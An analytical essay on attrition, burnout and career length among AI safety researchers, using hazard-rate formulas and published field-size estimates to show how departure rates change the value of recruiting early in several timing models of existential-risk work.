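# Attrition, burnout and career length in AI safety, and what they do to the value of recruiting early

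## What attrition, burnout and depreciation mean for a research field

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The field is small and depends mainly on the labour of specialists. Attrition is the departure of people from the field altogether. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by prolonged stress at work. Both reduce the field's stock of skill. Depreciation is the fraction of that stock lost in a year from any cause.

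These losses matter for planning because a field cannot store research labour as it can money. A foundation can hold back a million dollars this year and spend it, with any interest, in five years, but nobody can recover an hour of research that was not done today. Training people early is the closest substitute for storage. Someone who learns the work in 2026 and then does 1,600 hours of it a year will have done 16,000 hours by 2036 if they stay. In several models of when to spend money or effort on a future risk, early recruitment is more valuable for this reason, and how much more depends on whether recruits stay.

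In economics, *human capital* means the skills, knowledge and working relationships that people build through training and that let them produce useful work. As with a machine, the investment comes before the output, and in AI safety it includes the time of people who could otherwise be doing research themselves. Ryan Kidd, of the training programme MATS, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that producing a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate and often requires apprenticeship with a scarce group of mentors. This is a practitioner's judgement without figures, but if it is right, the field loses some of its capacity to train replacements when an experienced researcher leaves, as well as the research that person would have done.

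### How a field loses human capital

A research field loses capacity when people leave, when those who stay produce less, and when skills go out of date, but its headcount reflects only the departures. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 full-time researchers, suppose 45 leave during a year and nobody joins. If 100 of the remaining 955 are burnt out and work at half their usual pace, that is equivalent to losing another 50 people. If newer AI systems have also made some of what everyone knows less relevant, so that an average hour of work is worth 5% less, the field now has the capacity of about 860 of its original researchers. That is a 14% fall in capacity, compared with a 4.5% fall in headcount.

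The losses also differ in how long they last. The field loses six months of work when a researcher works at half pace for a year and then recovers, but when a researcher leaves for good, it loses all the years they would otherwise have stayed. A burnout rate therefore cannot simply be added to an attrition rate, because the loss from burnout depends heavily on how many people recover and how many eventually quit.

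People can leave a job without leaving the field, so departures from an employer need to be counted separately from departures from AI safety. A researcher who holds three safety jobs in six years, for example, has resigned twice but is still in the field. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of the AGI safety staff at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) The loss to AI safety as a whole could have been anything from almost nothing to all of those people's labour, depending on where they went next.

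The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes next. If a year of useful safety research counts as +1, someone who moves to another safety group still contributes about +1, minus a few weeks of settling in, while someone who becomes a schoolteacher contributes 0. Someone who moves to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, may contribute less than 0 if faster progress raises the risk. If that contribution is −0.5, for example, the loss is 1.5, compared with 1 for the teacher. People in the field disagree about how often capabilities work does such harm and how large the harm is. An attrition rate counts the teacher and the capabilities researcher as one departure each, so it measures lost labour but not any added risk.

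### Attrition rate, retention and expected stay

The attrition rate, *h*, is the chance per year that a person still in the field leaves it. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Suppose that it is the same for everybody and does not change over time. In any short interval *dt*, a fraction *h dt* of the people who remain will leave, so the number remaining, *N*, follows the equation dN/dt = −hN. Its solution gives retention, the share of a starting group still in the field after *t* years:

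R(t) = e^(−ht)

The dropout rate over the same period is 1 − e^(−ht). Adding up the retention curve over all future years gives the expected stay, 1/h. The half-life, the time by which half the group has left, is ln 2/h, or about 0.69/h. It is shorter than the expected stay because a few very long careers pull up the average. After 1/h years, 37% of the group are still in the field.

Studies usually report a dropout rate, *D*, over some number of years. Turning the formula round converts it into a yearly rate:

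h = −ln(1 − D)/t

If 20% of people drop out over five years, the annual attrition rate is −ln(0.8)/5, or about 4.5%. The expected stay is then about 22 years and the half-life about 15.5 years. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is a little low because the pool of people who can still leave shrinks every year. The error grows with the dropout rate. If 80% leave within five years, division gives 16% a year, but the correct figure is 32%.

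| Attrition rate per year | Retention after 5 years | Retention after 10 years | Expected stay | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 50 years | 35 years |
| 4.5% | 80% | 64% | 22 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 61% | 37% | 10 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 37% | 14% | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 22% | 5% | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

The expected stay of 22 years extrapolates from five years of observation by assuming a constant departure rate. It also ignores retirement, so at 4.5% a year, the formula leaves about 7% of the group still at work after 60 years. The timing of departures within the five years matters even more. Two groups can both lose exactly 20% of their members in five years and have very different average stays. If a fifth leave during the first year and everyone else completes a 30-year career, the average stay is about 24 years. If nobody leaves for four years and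 a fifth of those remaining leave each year from the fifth year on, it is about eight and a half years.

Departures may cluster early in careers. Newcomers find out whether the work suits them, and the least committed tend to leave first, so the average departure rate falls among those who remain even if no individual's chance of leaving has changed. Kidd's "high drop-out rate" also refers to the period when people are becoming researchers, when many of those who leave have not yet produced much. If departures do cluster early, a rate measured among beginners would overstate the losses among established researchers. Sudden events such as the closure of a large funder would weaken this pattern, because they can drive out people who had seemed settled.

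### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research, such as testing AI models for dangerous behaviour or studying their inner workings. The other 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and related matters. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work.

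McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of FTEs at each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The post describes the final estimate for each as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them active in 2025. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40. Google DeepMind has 30, which one commenter thought was at least ten too low. The count leaves out most staff at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time, as McAleese acknowledged, and everyone whose employer is not on the list.

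Most critics think the total is too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, as would happen if the count missed researchers until they had been working for some time, and suggested that the technical figure might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese thought this was a good observation but offered other explanations, including a longer list of organisations. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours also regards 1,100 as a possible undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" are working on the most important risks.

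Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on definitions, as a newer and narrower count shows. In March 2026 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, gives the tally as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists, compiled six months earlier, have only 105 technical and governance FTEs at the first three companies and do not include xAI. Most of the gap is much more likely to come from different definitions of safety work than from growth, since McAleese credits OpenAI with 25 FTEs and Olson's tally has about 200. For the field as a whole, these sources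 allow no estimate more precise than somewhere between 1,100 and a few thousand.

### What growth does and does not reveal about departures

Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is equally compatible with low and heavy attrition, because the two headcounts show only that 700 more people joined than left. If the field grew smoothly, people put in about 2,080 person-years of work over the period. At an attrition rate of 4.5% a year, about 90 people left and 790 joined. At 20% a year, about 415 left and 1,115 joined, so the field had to find and train over 300 more people to reach the same headcount.

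Some of the 700 may not be growth. McAleese's table of non-technical organisations lists 294 FTEs in 2025 at groups that already existed by 2022, but the estimate for the whole non-technical field in 2022 was only 100. Those groups may have expanded, but part of the rise is probably due to a wider search in 2025.

The yearly growth rates in the same analysis, 21% for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones, are even less useful for this purpose. McAleese drew the historical curve by applying each organisation's present size to every year since its founding. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began, and McAleese agreed with a commenter that the resulting total for 2015, about 50 FTEs, was too high. Under this method, an organisation that lost and replaced its entire staff in 2021 would appear as a flat line. The 2022 version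 of the analysis assumed instead that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size, which doesn't account for departures either.

Closures are the only kind of loss the data record, and they are ambiguous. Three technical groups with a total of 25 FTEs are listed as closing in 2024. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the oldest organisations in the field, with 10 FTEs. It also appears in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation that started in 2024 and has 5 FTEs. A list of organisations cannot show whether the people in these three groups stayed in AI safety, moved to AI companies or went elsewhere.

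Asking current staff how long they have been in the field does not solve this problem, because most people in a field that has long grown at 20% a year are recent arrivals. Their average experience would be only about five years even if nobody had ever left. With attrition of 4.5% a year, it would be about four years. Readers of a survey with that result could easily conclude that careers in AI safety last four years, when the expected stay at that attrition rate is 22 years.

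Measuring attrition requires a list of people who were in the field on a given date and a later record of what each of them is doing. These lists tend to be short, which makes the estimates imprecise. If 20 people out of a random sample of 100 have left after five years, sampling error means the true dropout rate could be from about 13% to 29%, and the expected stay from about 15 to 35 years. People who have left are also harder to trace. If 70 of the 100 are known to be still in the field, 10 are known to have left and 20 can't be found, the dropout rate in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

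## How a departure rate changes the value of recruiting early

Someone who joins AI safety today adds to the field's research only after training, only while they stay, and only while human safety research can still affect the outcome. That last period, the horizon, lasts *T* years, and either a catastrophe or AI systems that did all the research themselves would end it. If training takes *a* years and people leave at a constant rate *h*, then *a*, *h* and *T* determine how many working years the field can expect from one recruit.

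### Expected working years from one recruit

Adding up the retention curve, e^(−ht), from the end of training to the horizon gives the expected working years, *V*:

V = ∫ e^(−ht) dt, from t = a to t = T, = (e^(−ha) − e^(−hT))/h

If nobody left, *V* would be T − a. If people leave at rate h, and there is no training period and an unlimited horizon, *V* equals the expected stay, 1/h. Workforce planners use the same relation. For example, in *Over-Tenured Universities*, a study of how universities could reduce the share of their staff with permanent posts, Vaupel (1981) calculated that professors who leave at 4% a year stay for 25 years on average.

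| Attrition rate per year | Training time | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 4.4 years | 7.9 years | 12.6 years |
| 15% | None | 3.5 years | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 30% | None | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6.0 years | 10.7 years |
| 15% | 2 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 2 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

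These attrition rates are illustrative, as are those in the later examples unless a named study measured them.

Attrition matters most when the horizon is long. With no training time, raising the rate from 5% to 30% removes 41% of a recruit's expected work over five years but 74% over 20 years. Over a short period, even people who leave early do much of the work they could have done. Training time, by contrast, has its largest effect over short horizons. At 5% attrition, two years of training remove 43% of the expected work over five years but only 15% over 20. At 30% attrition, training removes a large share of the expected work at any horizon, because 45% of recruits leave before they finish it.

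Estimates of what a training programme achieves often depend on an assumption about *V*. In the discussion under *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, one contributor assumed that a new researcher does ten years of work, after adjusting for quality and discounting later years. At $30,000 per researcher, that is about 333 such years per million dollars. The contributor added that the result depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives.

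In the formula, discounting later work at a yearly rate has the same effect as adding that rate to *h*. If the quality adjustment makes no difference, ten years of work would require, for example, a 20-year horizon and a combined attrition and discount rate of only 8%. With a ten-year horizon and a combined rate of 15%, a million dollars would yield about 173 years of research, roughly half as much as in the first case.

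### What the field loses by waiting

The value of recruiting *early* depends on a comparison with recruiting later. Someone who joins *s* years from now has the same chance of staying for any given time, but has only T − s years before the horizon. As long as that leaves time to finish training, the loss from waiting is:

V(T) − V(T − s) = (e^(−h(T−s)) − e^(−hT))/h

Over a ten-year horizon with no training time, recruiting someone five years later reduces their expected work by 3.4 years at 5% attrition, 1.7 at 15% and 0.6 at 30%. The later recruit still does 56%, 68% and 82% of the work that the earlier one would have done. High attrition weakens the case for recruiting early more than the case for recruiting at all, because many of the early recruits would have left by the second half of the decade anyway. Training time increases the share of work lost to the delay. If recruits need two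 years of training, the later recruit does only 42%, 52% and 65% as much as the earlier one.

A funder could also invest the money while waiting. At 5% interest a year, it would grow by 28% in five years and pay for 28% more recruits, if the cost of recruiting stayed the same. If recruits needed no training, waiting would then yield 28% less research than recruiting at once at 5% attrition, but about 4% more at 30% attrition. This assumes that a year of research is equally useful whenever it happens. If the field most needs people just before the horizon, later recruits have an advantage because they have had less time to leave. At 15% attrition, someone who joins at the start of the ten years has a 22% chance of still being in the field at the end, compared with 47% for someone who joins halfway through.

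Expected departures also affect how much training is worth giving. In *Mortality Decline, Human Capital Investment, and Economic Growth*, Kalemli-Ozcan, Ryder and Weil modelled people who choose how long to study when they face a constant chance of dying each year. That chance plays the same role as *h*, and in their model falling mortality produces economically significant increases in schooling. The formula for *V* gives a similar result for AI safety. With a 20-year horizon, a first year of training has to raise a recruit's later output by at least 8% to be worthwhile at 5% attrition, and by at least 35% at 30% attrition. With a five-year horizon, the required gains are 28% and 50%.

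### Why one average rate misleads

The formula applies the same departure rate to everyone. If 70% of a group of recruits leave at a rate of 2% a year and the other 30% leave at 30% a year, 70% of the whole group remain after five years. Someone who knew only that figure would calculate a constant departure rate of 7.1% a year and expect 24% to remain after 20 years. In fact 47% would remain, because almost all the fast leavers would have gone by then but two thirds of the slow leavers would still be there.

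The attrition rate of the whole group falls from 10.4% at the start to 4.7% after five years and 2.7% after ten, so a retention forecast depends on when researchers measure attrition. Following these recruits for only one year would lead to a forecast of 15% retention after 20 years. Applying the rate for members with ten years' experience to newcomers would lead to a forecast of 58%.

This matters more over longer horizons. For the same group, the constant rate of 7.1% gives 7.2 expected working years over a decade, close to the true figure of 7.3. Over 20 years it gives 10.7, but the true figure is 12.5. Planners who expect human safety research to matter for only another ten years can use a single rate with little error, provided they measured it among newcomers over several years.

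*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), a study of how selection changes populations over time, traces the two-group model to 1955 research on labour mobility, which divided workers into movers and stayers. In the paper's simplest example, 80% of a population leave at a rate of 6% a year and the rest at 1%, and the overall rate falls towards 1% as the first group shrinks.

They also describe cases in which selection hides a growing risk. In one, 95% of a population face a steadily rising chance of leaving and the other 5% never leave. The observed rate first rises and then falls, because most of the people at risk have already left. The same could happen in AI safety if long periods of stress made some researchers more likely to leave each year. The attrition rate could then fall while conditions worsened for the people still at risk.

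Using an average rate to value an existing group can cause a large error. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, considered a firm whose customers renew or cancel a subscription each year. One third of new customers have a 90% chance of renewing each year and two thirds have a 50% chance. A customer who has renewed four times has an 84% chance of being in the group with the 90% chance. The average retention rate across all customers is 69%, which gives a value of $4.9 million. The correct value, which accounts for long-standing customers being more likely to renew, is $7.9 million, so the average rate undervalues the customer base by 38%. Fader and Hardie put the usual error at 25 to 50%.

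If AI safety also contains movers and stayers, using an average departure rate would undervalue its present members in the same way. Over a short horizon, the error would probably be smaller than in the subscription example, because Fader and Hardie count income over an unlimited future, discounted at 10% a year.

Academic careers show this kind of variation. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues analysed the publication histories of 3.5 million researchers in the United States in *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (2022). About 11% of the workforce published their last paper each year. Most of them were early in their careers, and the chance of leaving fell with each further year of publishing. Given how fast the workforce was growing, roughly a quarter of it would have had careers of ten years or more if everyone had faced the same 11% chance of leaving each year. The actual share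 was about 35%.

The study by Boothby and colleagues does not show how many people left research, because many scientists who stop publishing move to jobs in industry. It also excluded anyone with only one paper, so it misses some of the earliest departures. It is better evidence that departures are concentrated among newcomers than evidence for any particular attrition rate in AI safety.

### Recruits who recruit others

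80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* suggests that an hour spent recruiting and training people may enable many hours of direct work. The multiplication can continue if the new members recruit others in turn. Let *b* be the number of new recruits that each member brings in per year. If *b* and *h* stay constant, the number of members, *N*, follows the equation:

dN/dt = (b − h)N

Each member brings in b/h recruits on average before leaving, so the group grows only while *b* exceeds *h*. At 20 recruits a year per 100 members and 30% attrition, each member brings in only two thirds of a recruit, and the group shrinks. Over *T* years, one recruit and everyone who joins through them contribute (e^((b−h)T) − 1)/(b − h) working years, ignoring training. With *b* at 20%, that is 127 years over a 20-year horizon at 5% attrition, 34 years at 15% and 8.6 years at 30%. The highest figure is 15 times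 the lowest, compared with less than four times for a recruit who never recruits anyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord's claim that movement building is worth most when it happens early relies on recruits bringing in more recruits, so it is especially sensitive to attrition.

Boothby and colleagues use an equivalent equation for science as a whole. They subtract one from the replacement rate, which is the number of people who enter for each one who leaves, and multiply the result by turnover, the share of researchers who leave in a year, to get the growth rate. The replacement rate averaged 1.26 between 1990 and 2010, which with 11% turnover gives growth of about 3% a year. Chemistry and the earth and space sciences both grew 2 to 3% a year, but chemistry lost 13% of its researchers a year and the earth and space sciences lost 7%, so chemistry had to bring in about 15 newcomers a year for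 every 100 researchers, and the earth and space sciences about 10.

AI safety has grown much faster. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce AI risks grew by 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen to over a thousand. This equals continuous growth of about 43% a year, so new arrivals must have averaged about 43% of the field's size a year, plus enough people to replace those who left. *b* may have been lower than this arrival rate, because it excludes anyone who would have come without help from existing members, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI.

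A high *b* is also hard to sustain, because a field needs jobs for the people it trains. *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) estimates that an American engineering professor trains 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one can replace the professor, and the other 87% must find work elsewhere. AI safety organisations could face the same limit if they trained people faster than funders created posts. The people turned away would count as departures, so recruiting more people would raise *h*.

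Recruiting may also become harder as a movement does more of it. In an unfinished draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere (2021) models a movement that divides its people and money between direct work, recruitment and earning more money. In one numerical example, the movement loses 5% of its members a year through death and changing values, and doubling both the money and the labour used for recruitment brings in only 36% more recruits. If the movement follows the best plan in the model, it eventually grows at about 3% a year, because wages rise and recruiting becomes easier over time. A lower departure rate makes the movement larger but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If recruitment in AI safety has similarly diminishing returns, the gap between 127 and 8.6 working years greatly exaggerates the effect of attrition.

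Sempere also considers where the movement's labour should go in the very long run. When wages and productivity rise together, this depends on whether the movement's natural growth rate, before any deliberate recruitment, exceeds the adjusted return on its money. If more people leave than join without being recruited, the natural rate is negative, and almost all labour should eventually go into direct work as long as the adjusted return is positive. Because this result concerns the distant future, it doesn't rule out heavy recruitment at the start.

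### Keeping people compared with recruiting more

A field can grow by losing fewer people as well as by finding more. If a constant number of recruits, *R*, arrives each year whatever the field's size, then:

dN/dt = R − hN

The headcount approaches R/h, the level at which arrivals equal departures. Suppose AI safety has 1,100 people, gains 200 a year and loses 15% a year. Its headcount would eventually reach about 1,333. Either cutting attrition to 12% or recruiting 250 people a year would raise that figure by 25%, to about 1,667, but the two changes would take effect at different speeds.

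| Gain in headcount compared with no change | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition of 12% instead of 15% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| 250 recruits a year instead of 200 | 14% | 20% | 24% | 25% |

In the first year, extra recruitment adds 50 people, while lower attrition keeps about 33 who would have left. Lower attrition also slows the approach to the new equilibrium, because the remaining gap closes at the rate *h*. Vaupel found a similar effect when comparing ways to reduce the share of professors with permanent posts from 81% to 67%. Doubling attrition among professors with permanent posts would close 19% of the gap each year. Halving junior staff's chances of getting a permanent post would lead to the same final share but close only 9% of the gap each year.

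Counting heads gives a newcomer the same weight as an experienced researcher, which favours recruitment. Suppose the 1,100 existing members are fully trained and recruits produce nothing during two years of training. Over the first five years, cutting attrition to 12% adds about 320 years of productive work, while the extra 50 recruits a year add about 144. If training takes one year, cutting attrition adds about 345 and the extra recruits add about 285. Even a short training period can therefore put retention ahead of recruitment over a short horizon. The comparison leaves out costs, and a retention programme that must raise everyone's salary to keep 33 people could be far more expensive than training another 50.

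If funding fixes the number of posts, better retention doesn't increase headcount. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, modelled American professors, with universities hiring to replace leavers and fill any new posts. They found that later retirement reduced hiring by about 20% and explained more than half of the rise in professors' average age. If AI safety had exactly 1,100 funded posts, it would have 165 vacancies a year at 15% attrition and 132 at 12%. The lower rate would save money on training and keep more experienced staff, but 33 fewer newcomers would get jobs each year.

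The benefit of retention also depends on whose departures it prevents. In the earlier group of slow and fast leavers, lowering a slow leaver's attrition rate from 2% to 1% adds about 1.6 years of expected work over 20 years, while lowering a fast leaver's from 30% to 29% adds about 0.1. Taking one percentage point off everyone's rate raises the group's expected work by 9%, but cutting everyone's rate by a fifth raises it by only 5%. If everyone left at the average rate of 7.1%, the gains would be 8% and 12%, so using the average slightly understates the first gain and more than doubles the second.

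## Where models of timing put departures

Several models compare working now with working later on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of another catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) and Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) include no rate at which people leave. Sempere's draft models a movement that shrinks by 5% a year. Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) counts skilled researchers as part of a stock of research that decays at 3% a year. Neither rate comes from records of people leaving.

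| Model | What early labour earns | Can people leave? | Yearly loss | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | More labour later, lasting skills, a better direction | Only if the whole movement collapses | None | 25 to 35 years |
| Cotton-Barratt | A larger share of all the work done on a risk | No | None | Up to 70 years |
| Sempere | More members and money later | Yes | 5%, net of unprompted joining | Unlimited |
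| Cook and Corlouer | Research and influence that last until AGI arrives | Only as part of general decay | 3% for research, 25% for influence | Until AGI, at an uncertain date |

### Whether one early hour can produce a hundred

Ord begins with a reason to wait. People working on a distant threat can't see its details well, an effect he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Research on a specific risk could therefore be worth less than a tenth as much now as later.

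Some kinds of labour suffer less from nearsightedness because they help with whatever the risk turns out to be: course setting (working out what the movement should do), self-improvement (which includes education and gaining political influence), and growth (raising money or recruiting people). Ord recommended more of all three in the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

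This scheme defines self-improvement as lasting gains that need little upkeep, so a trained workforce counts only if few people leave. At 2% attrition, a field of 1,000 specialists has to train 20 replacements a year to stay the same size, and at 15% it has to train 150. The essay discusses only one way of losing people, the collapse of a whole movement, which very rapid growth could make more likely.

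Ord suggests that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later, but gives no calculation. The hours could come from compounding, if recruits bring in recruits of their own. Over 30 years, an hour becomes a hundred if the movement grows at 15.4% a year (ln 100/30). They could also come from the first recruits alone, if those people work steadily for 30 years and recruit nobody. Departures do far more damage to compounding:

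| Attrition rate per year | Hours produced by compounding growth | Hours produced by the first recruits alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 22 | 52 |
| 15% | 1.1 | 22 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 11 |

The compounding column treats 15.4% as the growth rate before departures. Ord may have meant net growth, since that is what observers of a movement see. The hundred hours would then still hold, but every 100 members would have to bring in about 20 newcomers a year at 5% attrition and 30 at 15%, compared with 15 if nobody left. Ord expects growth to level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, so a movement is unlikely to keep up any of these rates for 30 years.

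For an hour of recruiting to yield a hundred hours of later work without compounding, each full-time recruiter would have to bring in 3.3 full-time workers a year who all stay for 30 years. Sempere's numerical examples use only one or two recruits a year per recruiter. At one a year, an hour of recruiting yields about 16 hours of later work at 5% annual attrition and nearly 7 at 15%. Both figures are far below a hundred but are still good returns if the recruits would not have joined anyway and their work is as useful as the recruiter's.

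### How fewer colleagues later change the value of work now

Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on how many other people will work on the same problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to that total. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each hour is worth more.

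The first of the paper's two models compares an extra hour on safety for AI that arrives within 20 years with an extra hour on safety for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

value of early-AI work / value of late-AI work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Here 0.22 is the probability of early AI divided by the probability of late AI, 1.5 adjusts for nearsightedness, and 10 is the total work the late problem would receive divided by the total work the early problem would receive. Each number is the median of five to eight guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30.

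Attrition would affect that last ratio. Suppose AI arrives after 10 years in the early case and 45 in the late one, which are the midpoints of the two periods. A field whose yearly labour grows at 3.9% does ten times as much work in 45 years as in 10. If attrition rises by two percentage points and each member recruits as many people as before, growth slows to 1.9% and the ratio falls to 6.5. Early-AI work is then 2.1 times as valuable as late-AI work, down from 3.3.

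Higher attrition also favours doing research now over recruiting. Suppose a field of 1,100 people gains 200 a year whatever its size. Over 20 years, it does about 43,300 person-years of work at 5% annual attrition and 25,200 at 15%. If returns are logarithmic and we ignore work already done, an extra hour of direct research is worth 72% more at the higher rate. An extra recruit does only half as much work, 6.3 years instead of 12.6, but each of those years is also worth 72% more, so the recruit's value falls by only 14%. Counting hours alone therefore overstates how much attrition reduces the value of early recruitment, although a recruit is still worth only half as much relative to an hour of direct research.

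In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work. If someone increases the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total remains 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison between early-AI and late-AI work then depends on how likely each scenario is and how much work each has already received, because adding 1% to a smaller total takes less effort. Using the median guesses, early-AI work is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as late-AI work, so late-AI work is about one and a half times as valuable.

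This result can hold despite attrition. If all members recruit at the same rate and leave at the same rate, a field that is 1% larger today will be 1% larger at any later date, however high the attrition rate. The lead shrinks if the extra recruits leave sooner than other members, or if newcomers would have joined whatever the field's size. If AI arrives after either 10 or 45 years, a lead that shrinks by only 1.2% a year is enough to make the two kinds of work equally valuable. If it shrinks by 5% a year, early-AI work becomes 3.8 times as valuable as the other kind.

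Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates varied so much that replacing one person's guesses with another's could reverse the conclusion. A companion paper, *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), models people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it. Such a model could represent departures as a loss of inclination among people who had already joined.

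### A movement that shrinks by 5% a year

Sempere's draft is the only one of the four models with a separate decay term for people. The number of members, *L*, follows the equation:

dL/dt = r₂L + β₂e^(γ₂t) × (k₂^λ₂ × (l₂L)^(1−λ₂))^δ₂

The longer expression on the right side of the equation is recruitment. It depends on the money spent on recruiting, k₂, and the number of members who do it, l₂L. The constant β₂ measures how easy recruiting is at the start, γ₂ is the rate at which it gets easier, and λ₂ sets the relative importance of money and labour. Because δ₂ is only 0.44 in the main example, returns diminish quickly. The term r₂L covers every other change in membership. In the example, r₂ is −5% a year to account for death and "value drift" (members' values changing).

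r₂ isn't strictly an attrition rate, because it also includes people who join unprompted and any rise in members' productivity. A movement that lost 15% of its members a year and gained 10% through these other effects would have an r₂ of −5%. Sempere gives no data for the −5% figure, and in one appendix sets r₂ at −5% but describes it as −3%.

According to a bracketed note in the draft, "Phil", presumably the economist Philip Trammell, strongly suspects that r₂ is negative because drift and death greatly outweigh the gains. The eventual shift of labour into direct work depends only on the sign of r₂, so a movement that loses 1% a year eventually divides its labour the same way as one that loses 20%.

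The size of r₂ does affect how much a member is worth. Suppose a member can earn w₂ dollars a year for the movement. The March 2021 draft puts the value of an additional member at w₂/(δ − r₂), where δ is a discount rate of 0.5% a year. That comes to 18.2 years of earnings in the example, and doubling the decay to 10% reduces it by 48%, to 9.5 years. However, this formula doesn't solve the draft's own equation for a member's value. The correct solution appears in an earlier draft, which Sempere wrote in September 2020:

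value of a member = w₂/(r₁ − γ₁ − r₂)

r₁ is the 6% yearly return on the movement's investments, and γ₁ is the 3% yearly growth in what a member can earn. With these values, a member is worth 12.5 years of current earnings. Doubling the decay rate reduces this by 38%, to 7.7 years.

The movement's size falls by more than the value of a member, because faster decay also makes recruiting less worthwhile. Doubling the decay rate cuts spending on recruiting under the best plan by 58% and the number of recruits by 32%, and those recruits leave sooner. Long-run membership is 58% lower (63% with the incorrect formula). Long-run growth doesn't change, because in the model it depends only on the returns to recruiting and on how fast earnings rise and recruiting gets easier.

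These figures assume that the movement continues forever. Sempere simulated periods of up to 10,000 years and thought that a movement on the optimal path should aim to last as long as the major religions. The 2020 draft acknowledges that existential risks, including unaligned AI, might justify less patience. If members' work stopped mattering after ten years, doubling the decay rate would reduce a member's value by only 19%, compared with 29% if it stopped mattering after 20 years.

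The model probably understates what a research field loses through departures. It has no training period and treats all members alike, so a new recruit fully replaces someone with ten years' experience. In the model, the movement can also hire as much outside labour as it can afford, at the wage its own members could earn. AI safety organisations can't replace experienced researchers this easily if, as Kidd suggests, training new ones takes years and requires scarce mentors.

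### A research stock that includes the researchers

Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder that wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends money on research and on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve with the amount of research and influence accumulated by the time AGI arrives. In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year. They estimated that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3%.

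The stock of research, *R*, includes technical knowledge, safe AI models and skilled safety researchers. It follows the equation:

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λR

Here *x* is yearly spending on research. The exponent η is 0.3, so doubling spending produces only 23% more research. The exponent α allows existing research to make new research cheaper or more expensive, but is zero in the central case. The decay rate λ is −3% a year, which gives the stock of research a half-life of 23 years. Influence decays at 25% a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, because the AI companies a funder influences may become less important.

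The 3% comes from a guess about how quickly research goes out of date. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each input, and sometimes only five. The stated reasons for the decay are that research loses relevance or that people lose or forget it. They don't include researchers leaving, although researchers are part of the stock.

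The post also miscalculates the annual loss. It converts both ends of the range into 12% a year, but with its divisor of 38 years, only the 1% figure gives that result, and 30% gives about 3% (ln 0.30/38 = −0.032). The divisor should be 28, because 2050 was only 28 years away, and the guesses then imply a loss of between 4.3% and 16% a year. Cook chose 3%, which is below this range, perhaps because not all safety research was about language models.

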